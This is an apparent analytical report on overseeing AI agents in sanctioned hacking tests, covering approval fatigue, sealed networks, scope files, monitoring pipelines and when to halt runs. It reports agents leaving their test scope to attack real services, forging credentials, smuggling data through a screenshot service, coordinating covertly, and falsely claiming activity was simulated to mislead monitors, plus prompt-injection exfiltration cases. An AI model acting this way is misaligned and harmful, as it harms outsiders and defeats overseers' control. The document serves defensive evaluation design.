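### What approval rates can show

Some AI programming tools ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these requests. The company concludes that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

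Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate when few requests deserve refusal. If 2% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. Users who approve 93% are refusing too many, and they may still be approving some they should refuse. To judge whether people are careful, an evaluator needs to know how often they approve requests they should have refused.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They may have shifted from reviewing each request to watching the whole run. That works only if they notice when the agent goes off course, and some harmful actions finish before anyone can interrupt.

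For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users are more likely to know of incidents and also have more requests to approve, but the result does not support the idea that warning people about incidents makes them careful.

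*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request had too little information to judge. For example, a user who approves running an ordinary-looking setup script also approves whatever code is inside it. Because the reports cover only accidents, they can't show how often approval fails, but they do show that some failures come from the request rather than the person reading it.

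In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. When people judged every action, about 40% of the excessive ones went through. When people first set general rules, such as "always ask before deleting", they faced about 11 requests instead of 18, but about 60% of the excessive actions went through. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

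The group with fewer requests did no better, which suggests that the number of requests wasn't the main problem. The two designs differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue, but it shows that reducing requests isn't enough. Some participants may also have approved an excessive action because they thought it was useful. Rarity can't explain the approvals, because more than a third of the actions were excessive.

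*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied how people's reviews of code written by AI agents changed over time. As reviewers approved more of the code, they wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper argues that this fits habituation better than justified trust, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But careful reviewers would also find less to comment on if the agents' code improved, and the paper acknowledges that it can't fully exclude justified trust. Planting known faults in the code would help settle the question, because reviewers should miss more of them over time only if they are becoming less attentive.

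### Correct warnings that reviewers dismissed

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains its models, were faulty. Reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' correct flags as false positives.

Anthropic had to fix more than 10% of its environments during that spring's freeze, so the rarity of real problems is a poor explanation for these dismissals. The backlog may have put reviewers under pressure. Past false alarms may also have made them sceptical, since Anthropic now plans to improve the monitors' precision as well as tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

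Anthropic does not say how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed or why. Making a few mistakes in thousands of decisions would mean something very different from wrongly dismissing one flag in three. To tell whether fatigue or bad criteria caused the mistakes, the company could have rested reviewers judge the dismissed cases without seeing the original verdicts. If they made the same mistakes, bad criteria would be the more likely cause.

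### Planting known cases

Airports in many countries use threat image projection, software that inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain that airports use the system mainly to train screeners and monitor each one's performance. They tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

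In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts improved detection of the real Ts without increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students, detection rose from 68% to 76%. The added displays increased the number students had to review by 20% in the first experiment and by more in the later ones.

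The benefit did not extend to targets the researchers never planted. When students searched for both T and O but saw only one of them in the planted displays, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often. An evaluator who plants only port sweeps may therefore train reviewers to find port sweeps without making them any better at noticing a malicious software package.

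Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that when Wolfe and colleagues inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, people found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases in cancer screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Separately from keeping reviewers alert, planted cases can also measure how well a whole monitoring system performs, including its automatic stages.

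Feedback on ordinary cases may make reviewers more likely to miss rare harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every decision whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that no target was there, so people learn to expect none. Feedback on planted cases has the opposite effect because it makes targets seem more common. An evaluator should therefore be wary of telling reviewers after each dismissal that they were right.

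### Breaks, second readers and written reasons

Mackworth's experiments and later ones like them provide good evidence for shorter shifts. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in vigilance. But more frequent handovers could leave reviewers without the memory of earlier alerts that they may need to recognise a pattern across a long run.

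A second reader helps less in practice than in theory. If two readers each miss 30% of harmful runs independently, together they miss only 9%, but two readers who both expect an alert to be harmless tend to make the same mistake. Becker and colleagues report that a second reader reduced the effect of rarity in one study but not in another, and that the cost may be prohibitive. A second reader, like a second monitor, would probably add more by checking different information, and also by not seeing the first reader's decision.

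There is little direct evidence that requiring a written reason for each dismissal helps. It could slow down a reviewer who would otherwise close an alert with one click, but slowing people down has a poor record in visual search. Becker and colleagues list a forced delay among the remedies that failed to eliminate the effect of rarity, along with recording people on video and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Reviewers can also start to write the same stock reason each time. In the SOC study by Moosmann and colleagues, employees mostly made correct decisions but rarely gave a correct justification, so a plausible reason is poor evidence that someone checked. Reviewers might also escalate doubtful alerts to avoid the writing, which would pass the work to somebody else.

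Another remedy is to ask people to pick the item most like the target instead of deciding whether a target is present. When researchers did this, the effect of rarity disappeared. But this method produces a suspect in every display, and when other researchers asked people to decide whether that suspect was really a target, the effect came back. An evaluator could ask reviewers to pick the most suspicious run in each batch. That would guarantee a close look at some runs, but someone would still have to decide whether to act.

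An easier change, based on Fleck and Mitroff's correction key, could be to let reviewers reopen an alert they have just closed. This would let them correct slips, but it would not help a reviewer who still believes the alert was harmless.

### An innocent explanation for every alert

That belief is easy to hold on a sanctioned attack task, because "it's part of the test" explains a port sweep, a stolen password or a malicious package equally well and is usually true. In the example based on Anthropic's runs, a reviewer who closed every alert with this explanation would be right 99.8% of the time and would miss all the harm. The reviewer would seldom learn to stop doing this, because a wrong dismissal may not be discovered for months, if at all.

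Airport screeners can open a suspicious bag and see whether it contains a gun. It is harder for a reviewer to tell whether a suspicious run is harmful, because the log shows an attack either way. The responders who traced the June port sweep at OpenAI investigated the alert and found evidence that supported the innocent explanation.

Breaks, planted cases and second readers can make a reviewer more willing to look for harm, but they can't supply missing information about what the agent was allowed to attack. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious without that information will escalate more permitted attacks.

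Planted cases could, however, test whether reviewers use the information they have. An evaluator could prepare pairs of attack transcripts that differ only in whether the target address is permitted. Reviewers who judged both the same way would be reacting to the attack rather than its target. If they did so even with the list of permitted addresses in front of them, the evaluator could replace the question "Is this part of the test?" with "Which entry on the list permits this address?"

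## Declaring the test in advance and watching its boundary

Someone has to write a list of permitted addresses before a reviewer can name the entry that covers a particular address. Companies that hire people to break into their systems have long written such lists, because their own security staff would otherwise struggle to tell the hired attackers from real ones.

### How human testers identify themselves

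NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook from the US standards agency, recommends written rules of engagement that both sides sign before a test begins. The rules list which systems the testers may attack and which are off limits, such as a payroll database. They also set the testing hours, name the people to call and prohibit particular actions. If another company owns part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing too.

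The testers also register the network addresses they will attack from. When a detector raises an alert, staff can use its source address and time to compare it with the testers' log of commands. NIST allows staff to set their detectors to ignore the registered addresses during the test. Doing this with an AI agent would be a mistake because the evaluator most needs to know when the agent breaks the rules, so the machines that run attack tasks need closer monitoring than the rest of the network.

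Registering addresses in advance would spoil a test of whether security staff notice an attack, so only a few people know that such a test is happening. The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how banks and other financial companies in Europe should run these tests on their live systems. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*, the ECB uses this framework for the tests that EU law requires of significant banks.

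The bank's defenders don't know about the attack phase, which lasts 14 or 15 weeks. A small control team knows about it and must be able to find out what the defenders have detected. The ECB recommends placing some of the control team's members at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents, so that a serious alarm reaches someone who can recognise the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) has the testers set out their attack steps and techniques beforehand, so the control team can compare an alert with specific planned actions.

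Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the control team lets the defenders respond as they would to a real attack. It steps in only if their response would damage the business or involve outsiders who should not be involved, for example by shutting down critical servers or reporting the attack to the police.

### Two tests that looked real

In August 2018, two technology companies warned the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) about a website that imitated the login page of its voter database. As Barrow reported in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (2018), the DNC and its database contractor concluded that somebody was preparing to steal passwords. The hosting company suspended the account, and the DNC contacted federal law enforcement. The site turned out to belong to a contractor for the Michigan Democratic Party, which wanted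 to test its security.

CyberScoop reports that the Michigan party's chairman confirmed approving the test, but the DNC and the database's operators had not authorised it. The party didn't control the database, and nobody who received the warning knew it had given permission. Mistaking the test for an attack did little harm, and the DNC was right to assume an attack when it had no record of a test. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders made the more dangerous mistake of taking an out-of-scope action for a permitted part of a test.

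In the other case, on 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, displayed test data showing a mass Soviet attack. The U.S. Space Force says the test was supposed to use an off-line backup system, but the data got into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how ten fighter aircraft took off, followed by the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

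Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and its operators could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But the warning satellites and radars, which also sent their data directly to other command centres, had detected no launches. Officers noticed the discrepancy within a minute and judged the attack false in under six minutes.

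Early press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, and Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that later tests could not reproduce the failure. The military therefore had to prevent a repeat without knowing the exact cause. It banned connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and planned a separate test site. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, put the cost of fixing the test procedures, the facilities and a faulty chip at over $16 million.

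NORAD's operators resolved the confusion by checking instruments that the test data could not reach. For someone monitoring an agent, the nearest equivalent is a network log that the agent can't edit.

### Writing the rules for an agent

For an agent, the rules of engagement can be a file that software reads. For an exercise with, say, 20 machines, the file would list their addresses, what the agent may do to each, any other services it may use and when the run starts and ends. Everything else would be out of scope. The evaluator could generate the prompt, the firewall's rules and the monitor's instructions from this one file, so that they agree. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt ruled out internet access but the network allowed it.

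The next step is to restrict the network so that the agent can reach only what the file lists. The model usually runs on other computers, so the sandbox needs a connection to it. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to allow only that connection by default and to keep the access keys for it outside the sandbox.

The evaluator then has to check that the sandbox is secure. Anthropic wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the tested model try to escape. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then attempts a real escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the test, which runs without an internet connection and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

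Anthropic recommends doing this at length because evaluations can involve thousands of runs. If an agent escapes in one run in 1,000, a 20-run trial has only a 2% chance of revealing the problem, but a 5,000-run evaluation has a 99% chance of at least one escape.

Evaluators should also confirm that the task can be solved. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be solvable but very hard, and agents may have spent longer on them, so this doesn't show that impossibility drove the agents to the board.

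An evaluator can check a task by running a known solution from start to finish. This is simple if the evaluator planted the weakness, but a task built on a flaw in real software may have no known solution. Dropping every task without one would remove some of the hardest tasks, which may be the most informative about the strongest models. A check beforehand also can't detect a target that fails later, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents, so software should keep checking that the target is up throughout the run.

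Once the run starts, the monitor raises an alert on any contact outside the file's limits, whether or not the contact looks malicious.

### Why this alert can be precise

On a sealed network, an agent can attack every permitted target without contacting anything outside. The permitted attacks that flood a detector of malicious behavior with alerts therefore trigger none at the boundary.

Some false alarms remain. For example, an operating system may check an outside server for updates or the time. These contacts are repetitive, so the evaluator can find them in a trial run and either switch them off or add them to the file.

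A firewall can compare a destination with a list without reading the agent's reasoning, so the result doesn't change if the agent writes that everything is simulated. It can also respond earlier. Opus 4.7's first connection to the real company's website would have raised an alert before the agent had read or deleted anything. If the firewall also blocks the connection, the company is safe even if nobody reads the alert promptly.

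The alert does not show how serious the contact was, because opening one public web page and stealing a customer database both cross the boundary. But a reviewer who knows that the run has left its scope can examine what the agent did without first working out whether the activity was part of the test.

### What changed after July 2026

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. AISI and OpenAI also announced changes.

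| | Anthropic's requirements for evaluators | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default | Only with a specific justification | None for high-risk work, except through a cached service where needed |
| Checks | Sealed network, escape attempts, solvable task | Task correctly specified and solvable as intended | Regular automated attacks on its own research systems |
| Monitoring | Reasoning, actions and traffic, by a monitor that knows the scope | Live, able to flag or block out-of-scope actions | Several independent network controls, plus monitoring of reasoning |

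Anthropic also requires every prompt to state the permitted targets, actions and network limits, phrased as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still makes sense, but "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the agent a reason to believe that the real internet is a simulation.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the system prompt and software from Codex, its programming product, could cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate. But 1% of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would be seven agents, so the evaluator would still need a barrier that stops agents that ignore instructions.

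Anthropic's blocking monitor adds such a barrier to the company's own tests. Unexpected internet access is a clear sign that an agent has crossed the test's boundary, but an escape attempt is harder to classify because many exercises involve breaking out of one machine into another. A monitor needs to know the test's scope to tell a practice machine from the sandbox that contains it.

AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is adding them to its cyber ranges. AISI reasons that containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its limits.

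OpenAI is putting one layer of network controls around each sandbox and an independent layer around the computing cluster, so an agent that breaks through the first still has to get past the second. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. A typical one is a fake password that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. On an attack task, the evaluator would have to put the fake password outside the permitted targets, because an agent told to break into a server will probably try any password it finds there.

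OpenAI was still working on several of these measures when it described them in August. None of the three organisations said in its announcement how often the new alerts fire on ordinary runs, so the alerts' precision is still uncertain.

### Hard cases for a boundary

If an exercise needs the internet, the evaluator could list the permitted sites, but a permitted site can allow actions the evaluator didn't anticipate. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, its product for office work, which could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request uses the account assigned to that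 session.

An evaluator could similarly let agents download from a site but not post to it. This would have hindered Mythos 5, which needed to submit code and create accounts. But a request that looks read-only can do more than read. In the OpenAI incident, an agent put a small program in a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The program fetched data from elsewhere, and the agent read the data from the screenshot. A safer option is to store copies of useful tools inside the sealed network, although the evaluator then has to predict which tools an agent will need.

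When an exercise needs internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope runs. The condition is sensible, but meeting it requires a monitor that can recognise harm among many permitted contacts, a difficulty that sealing the network avoids.

A shared service can give an agent access to the internet even when the agent has no connection of its own. OpenAI's agents were allowed to contact the package server, and they exploited it to reach the internet. A monitor at the edge of the sandbox would have recorded only permitted traffic. The evaluator must also monitor the server's outbound connections, or load it with packages beforehand and disconnect it from the internet.

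Even an alert on the server's traffic might not have identified the agent responsible, because many workloads used the same login. NIST tells human testers never to share administrator accounts, so that the organisation can monitor each tester. Giving each run its own login would let the organisation monitor each agent in the same way.

A fictional company's name can also match a real one. This is harmless on a sealed network, but if the seal fails, an agent searching for the name may find the real company. The scope should therefore list addresses, and the monitor should check the agent's targets against those instead of names. Designers can also use domain names ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.

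The PyPI case shows that avoiding names that belong to someone isn't enough. Nobody owned the name of the missing package, so Mythos 5 could claim it. The designers could have registered the name themselves or given the exercise its own copy of the registry.

Finally, the scope file can be wrong. If it leaves out something the exercise needs, a trial run of the known solution will fail and reveal the mistake. A file that permits too much is more dangerous because everything appears to work. Suppose an evaluator means to permit a block of 256 addresses but enters a range of 65,536. If the prompt, firewall and monitor are all configured from that file, none of them will exclude the extra addresses.

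The evaluator can reduce this risk by comparing the file with a separate inventory of the machines built for the exercise. Any permitted address that isn't in the inventory needs an explanation. A second person should also approve the file, much as both sides sign the rules for a test run by people.

NIST recommends that human testers who are unsure about the scope meet the organisation's contact person to settle the question. Many agents have nobody to ask during a run, so they have to guess or give up. An evaluator could give them a command that pauses the run and sends a question to a person, but agents that overlook their doubts, as Mythos 5 mostly did, might not use it.

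### What a sealed test loses

The main argument against sealing a test is that real attackers can use the internet. An agent that can't look up documentation or download an unusual tool may score lower than it would in a real attack, and its developer may then choose safeguards that are too weak. This is why AISI wants its new controls to preserve as much realism as possible.

The size of the loss is uncertain. An evaluator could measure it by running the same exercise with stored tools and with open internet access, but the runs with open access would bring back the danger.

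Stating the scope in the prompt makes the test less informative about whether a model would avoid harming outsiders without being told. AISI discovered how far Mythos 5 would go partly because nobody had told the model to leave real people alone. But an evaluator can study that behavior separately with made-up command results, as AISI did afterwards, without exposing anyone to a real attack.

Sealing off an agent can also hide it from the evaluator's security tools. Claude Cowork originally ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Customers' security teams complained that their software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic offered logs they could retrieve afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. Evaluators who move agents into stronger sandboxes may need to build new monitoring inside them.

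Security tests of human defenders often rely on secrecy to be realistic. NIST warns that administrators who expect a test sometimes tighten their security only while it lasts. A bank that tells its defenders about a TIBER-EU test may not get its certificate. But a capability test measures the agent rather than the people monitoring it, so they can know the whole scope without making the test less realistic.

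### When the prompt claims permission

A monitor should not take the scope from the prompt alone, because anyone can write that an attack is authorised. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was doing defensive testing.

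By Bayes' rule, a claim of permission is evidence of authorisation only to the extent that authorised users make it more often than attackers do, and attackers can easily copy the wording that honest testers use. More detail doesn't help much, since an attacker can also invent a client, a contract number and a list of targets.

Even a legitimate user can unknowingly give an agent harmful instructions. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by persuading an employee to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but it also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its classifiers had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user. It concludes that only limits on the files Claude could read and the addresses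 it could contact would have prevented this.

Human testers face the same doubts when someone catches them breaking in. NIST suggests they carry a short memo describing what they may do and naming a contact in the organisation's security group. Anyone could forge the memo, but a suspicious employee can call the security group to check it. The employee should look up the group's number independently, because a forged memo could list an accomplice's number.

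A monitor can make the equivalent check by looking up the run in the evaluator's own records. It should ignore claims of permission in the agent's notes, summaries of the agent's earlier work, and messages from other agents. The records must also show that whoever gave permission controls the target. The Michigan party gave permission for a test on a target it did not control.

This check depends on the security of the software behind it. In June 2026, an agent at OpenAI sent the package server a forged administrator credential with an invalid signature, and the server returned a valid credential. In another run, agents copied the server's signing key and used it to make credentials that the server accepted. The scope file and the keys that protect it therefore belong on a system that the agents can't reach, even through a shared service.

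## Sorting alerts and deciding when to stop a run

A secure record of the scope lets an evaluator check a single alert properly. On a busy day there may be hundreds of alerts, and someone has to decide which to read first and how sure to be before ending a run. Security staff call the sorting triage.

### From a flagged action to a stop

A triage pipeline passes alerts through several stages, so that only a few of them reach the slow and expensive checks. For sanctioned attack tasks, it could have four stages:

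| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who can end the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | Every command, result and network connection, plus the scope file | Flagged actions; boundary violations go straight to the stop | Software, for boundary violations only |
| Second reader (a model) | Flagged actions and those around them, the scope file, network logs, ownership records | A severity level and a short summary, or a dismissal | Nobody, but the model can pause the run |
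| Human review | The summary and the original log | A dismissal that names the scope entry permitting the action, or an order to stop | The reviewer on call |
| Stop | The order or the boundary violation | A frozen copy of the run and a notice to the security team | Already ended; a restart needs separate approval |

If only the team running a test can stop it, that team has a reason to wait, because stopping early loses results and the damage from continuing may fall on outsiders. The reviewer on call should be able to end any run without asking the team, and someone outside the team should approve any restart. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched after a restart. OpenAI now plans to specify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve restoration.

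OpenAI has since built a similar pipeline. SecurityWeek reports that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anomalies to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. High-priority alerts then page security and research staff. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

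The pipeline that Anthropic described in April 2026 for monitoring its own staff's agents ended less formally. The second stage gave researchers about 30 summaries a week. They reported anything strange they confirmed on the company's Slack, and staff weighed several factors to decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Anthropic had not measured how well these investigations worked. Offline monitoring leaves time for some discussion because the action is already over, but during a live test the agent keeps working while people talk.

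### What the queue costs in staff

Suppose an evaluator runs 2,000 attack tasks a day and a reviewer needs 20 minutes per alert. If the first filter flags 2% of runs, reviewers need about 13 hours to read the day's 40 alerts. If it flags 40%, they need about 267 hours, which would take 45 people reading for six hours each.

A second filter can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. Suppose 2 of the 2,000 runs are harmful, the first filter flags 95% of harmful runs, and the second keeps 95% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones.

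| | First filter flags 2% | First filter flags 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 40 | 800 |
| Reviewer-hours without the second filter | 13 | 267 |
| Alerts left after the second filter | 5.6 | 82 |
| Reviewer-hours with the second filter | 1.9 | 27 |
| Precision before and after | 5%, then 32% | 0.2%, then 2.2% |
| Recall before and after | 95%, then 90% | 95%, then 90% |

Over 100 days there would be 200 harmful runs. The first filter would miss 10 of them, and the second would discard another 9 or 10. The evaluator could recover the runs the second filter discards by dropping that filter, but each recovered run would take about 120 extra reviewer-hours in the 2% case and about 2,500 in the 40% case. Reviewers would also miss some harmful runs. If they recognise 80% of those they see, overall recall falls to 72%.

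Twenty minutes may also be too short. A reviewer reading all 1,881 actions of the Mythos 5 run in that time would have about 0.6 seconds for each. Reviewers would instead rely on the summary and check parts of the log, so the quality of the summary affects what they catch.

A team can have enough reviewer hours and still answer alerts too slowly. Forty alerts a day would keep a single reviewer, on duty around the clock, busy 56% of the time. But if the alerts arrived at random, each would wait an average of 12.5 minutes behind earlier ones, and the average time to an answer would be 32.5 minutes. The second filter would cut that to about 21 minutes. Real alerts tend to arrive in bursts, which makes the waits longer. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours also takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks, even if there is little to read.

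### When both stages read the same excuse

The calculation assumes that the second filter works equally well on every kind of harmful run, which is unlikely if both stages read the agent's reasoning. Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated misled Anthropic's offline monitor and would probably have misled a second model reading the same text.

Suppose agents make this false claim in one harmful run in five, and each stage catches 5% of those runs and 95% of the other harmful runs. The first stage then catches 77% of all harmful runs, and the second catches 94% of the harmful runs it receives. The second stage does well when tested on the first stage's alerts because most runs with the false claim never reach it. Together, the two stages catch only 72% of harmful runs, and almost none of those with the false claim.

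An evaluator could instead have a second model read every run, and raise an alert if either model flags it. If the second model read the same reasoning as the first and shared its weakness, recall would rise only from 77% to 82%. A second model that read the commands, network logs and scope file, and caught 80% of both kinds of harmful run, would raise recall to 95%, even though it is worse than the first on ordinary cases. The evaluator would also get both models' false alarms, so the combined alerts would need a good filter.

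The same false claim can reach the human reviewer through the summary. To prevent this, the summary could start with the address the agent contacted and whether the scope file lists it. It could then give the agent's explanation separately, labelled as such.

### Pausing by default

Under its plan after the incident, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitors that read its models' reasoning detect something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

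Under this rule, staff pause a run when they are uncertain. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert. If that alert had paged staff immediately and they had followed the new rule, they would have paused at about 12:33 instead of 17:37.

A run of 1,881 actions over 10 to 34 hours averages roughly 30 to 95 actions every half hour, and a single action can publish a malicious package that other systems install within the hour. A paging rule limits damage that builds up over hours, but only a blocking monitor or a firewall can prevent damage done in seconds.

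### The break-even probability

An evaluator could instead let a run continue by default until somebody shows that it is doing harm. Which default is better depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be to stop a harmless run or let a harmful one continue.

Let p be the probability that an alert points to real harm, D the further damage that a halt would prevent, and C the cost of halting the run, including lost results and the work of starting again. Letting the run continue has an expected cost of p × D. Halting it costs C. Halting is therefore cheaper when:

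p > C / D

If halting a run costs $2,000 and would prevent $200,000 of damage when the alert is real, halting breaks even at a 1% chance that the alert is real. In the 2% case from the staffing example, an unfiltered alert has a 5% chance of being real, so halting is worthwhile. In the 40% case, the chance is only 0.2%, and halting on every alert would cost more than it saved. After the second filter, the chance is 2.2%, so halting is worthwhile.

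Waiting until harm is more likely than not sets the threshold at 50%, which makes sense only if the preventable damage is less than twice the loss from halting the run. If OpenAI's responders treat 99% certainty that a run is harmless as conclusive, they pause it whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, which fits damage of 100 times that loss. The higher damage estimate is much easier to defend for a test that might reach a stranger's live database.

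D is hard to estimate, partly because a few runs can do far more damage than the typical one. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful runs do $10,000 of damage and one does $10 million. The average is about $110,000, which gives a break-even probability of 1.8%. An evaluator who had seen only typical cases would calculate 20% and let far too many runs continue. Some harm, such as the exposure of private messages, also has no obvious price.

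The damage includes the developer's own losses. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the incident, including some for its Astra model, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Ending one evaluation run in June looks like a small loss by comparison, though nobody on call that day could have known how large the later losses would be.

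A temporary pause costs less than a permanent stop, so it is justified at a lower probability of harm. If a half-hour pause costs $50 and would prevent $20,000 of damage, it is worthwhile when that probability is above 0.25%. An evaluator could pause a run as soon as an alert arrives, investigate, and end the run only if the probability of harm is still above the higher threshold for a permanent stop. OpenAI has built a monitor for long-running work that can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alert was false. In an attack test, the user would be the evaluator, who wants the result, so someone else should approve resuming the run.

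### The case against easy pauses

Pauses that each do little harm can be a serious problem in large numbers. In the 2% case without a second filter, the evaluator would pause about 38 harmless runs a day, or more than 1,100 a month. Staff who always find that nothing was wrong may start to approve every resumption without reading the log. The teams losing time may ask for exemptions or a higher threshold, and each request will look reasonable because nearly every past pause was a mistake. A strict rule could therefore give less protection than a milder one that people continue to follow.

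Stopping runs also distorts test results, because monitors are most likely to stop the long runs that hard tasks need. Suppose a model would solve a task in 40 of 100 runs, and the monitor wrongly stops 30% of those successful runs and 10% of the others, leaving 28 successes. The measured success rate is 28% if stopped runs count as failures and 34% if they are left out. Both are below the model's actual rate of 40%, so a developer might choose weaker safeguards.

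Resuming a paused run avoids this only if the evaluator freezes the agent, its target and any timers together. If the practice machines keep running, a login may expire or the target may shut down on schedule. Anthropic's internal research model began scanning thousands of outside addresses after its target had shut down automatically, so a pause that leaves the target's timer running could cause the kind of behaviour it was meant to prevent.

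These are good reasons to limit automatic stops to cases with strong evidence. Anthropic limits its blocking monitor in this way and tells outside evaluators to end any exercise that violates its scope. On a sealed network, such stops should end few harmless runs early. The distortion also matters less for a run that has left its scope, because its result was no longer a fair measure of the task.

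The system can sort the remaining alerts by severity. A connection to a target outside the scope file could end the run and page someone. An agent that starts looking for a disposable email address or studying the maintainers of a real project has harmed nobody yet, so the system could pause the run and ask the reviewer on call. An alert about an unusual attack on a permitted target could wait until morning. OpenAI is developing similar severity levels, whose triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing a third party's security controls. Those triggers would have covered the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May.

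Audits of dismissed alerts can show whether the levels and filters are too lenient, but random audits are slow. In the 2% case, the second filter dismisses about 34 alerts a day, and only about one in 360 of these is real. An auditor who rechecked 10 a day would spend more than three hours a day and find a real one about every 36 days. Rechecking all dismissals that involved an address outside the scope file would be more efficient, along with a small random sample to catch mistakes nobody anticipated. The auditor should not see the first verdict.

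### Stopping more than one run

A reviewer who orders a stop may not know how many runs it needs to cover. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test entirely the next day. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every workload using the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, however, it found and shut down another version with little traffic. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

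Ending the runs also leaves behind whatever the agents created. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents in a separate test had found a signing key and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in the package server, and had used them to become administrators again. A stop order should therefore cover shared storage and credentials as well as running agents.

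Responders should copy this material before deleting it, because files the agents had stored first linked OpenAI to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Testing with planted cases

An evaluator can test the whole pipeline by planting runs known to be out of scope and checking which ones get stopped. The planted runs show where the pipeline misses real harm, whether at the first filter, the second reader, the queue or the reviewer. They also help reviewers stay alert.

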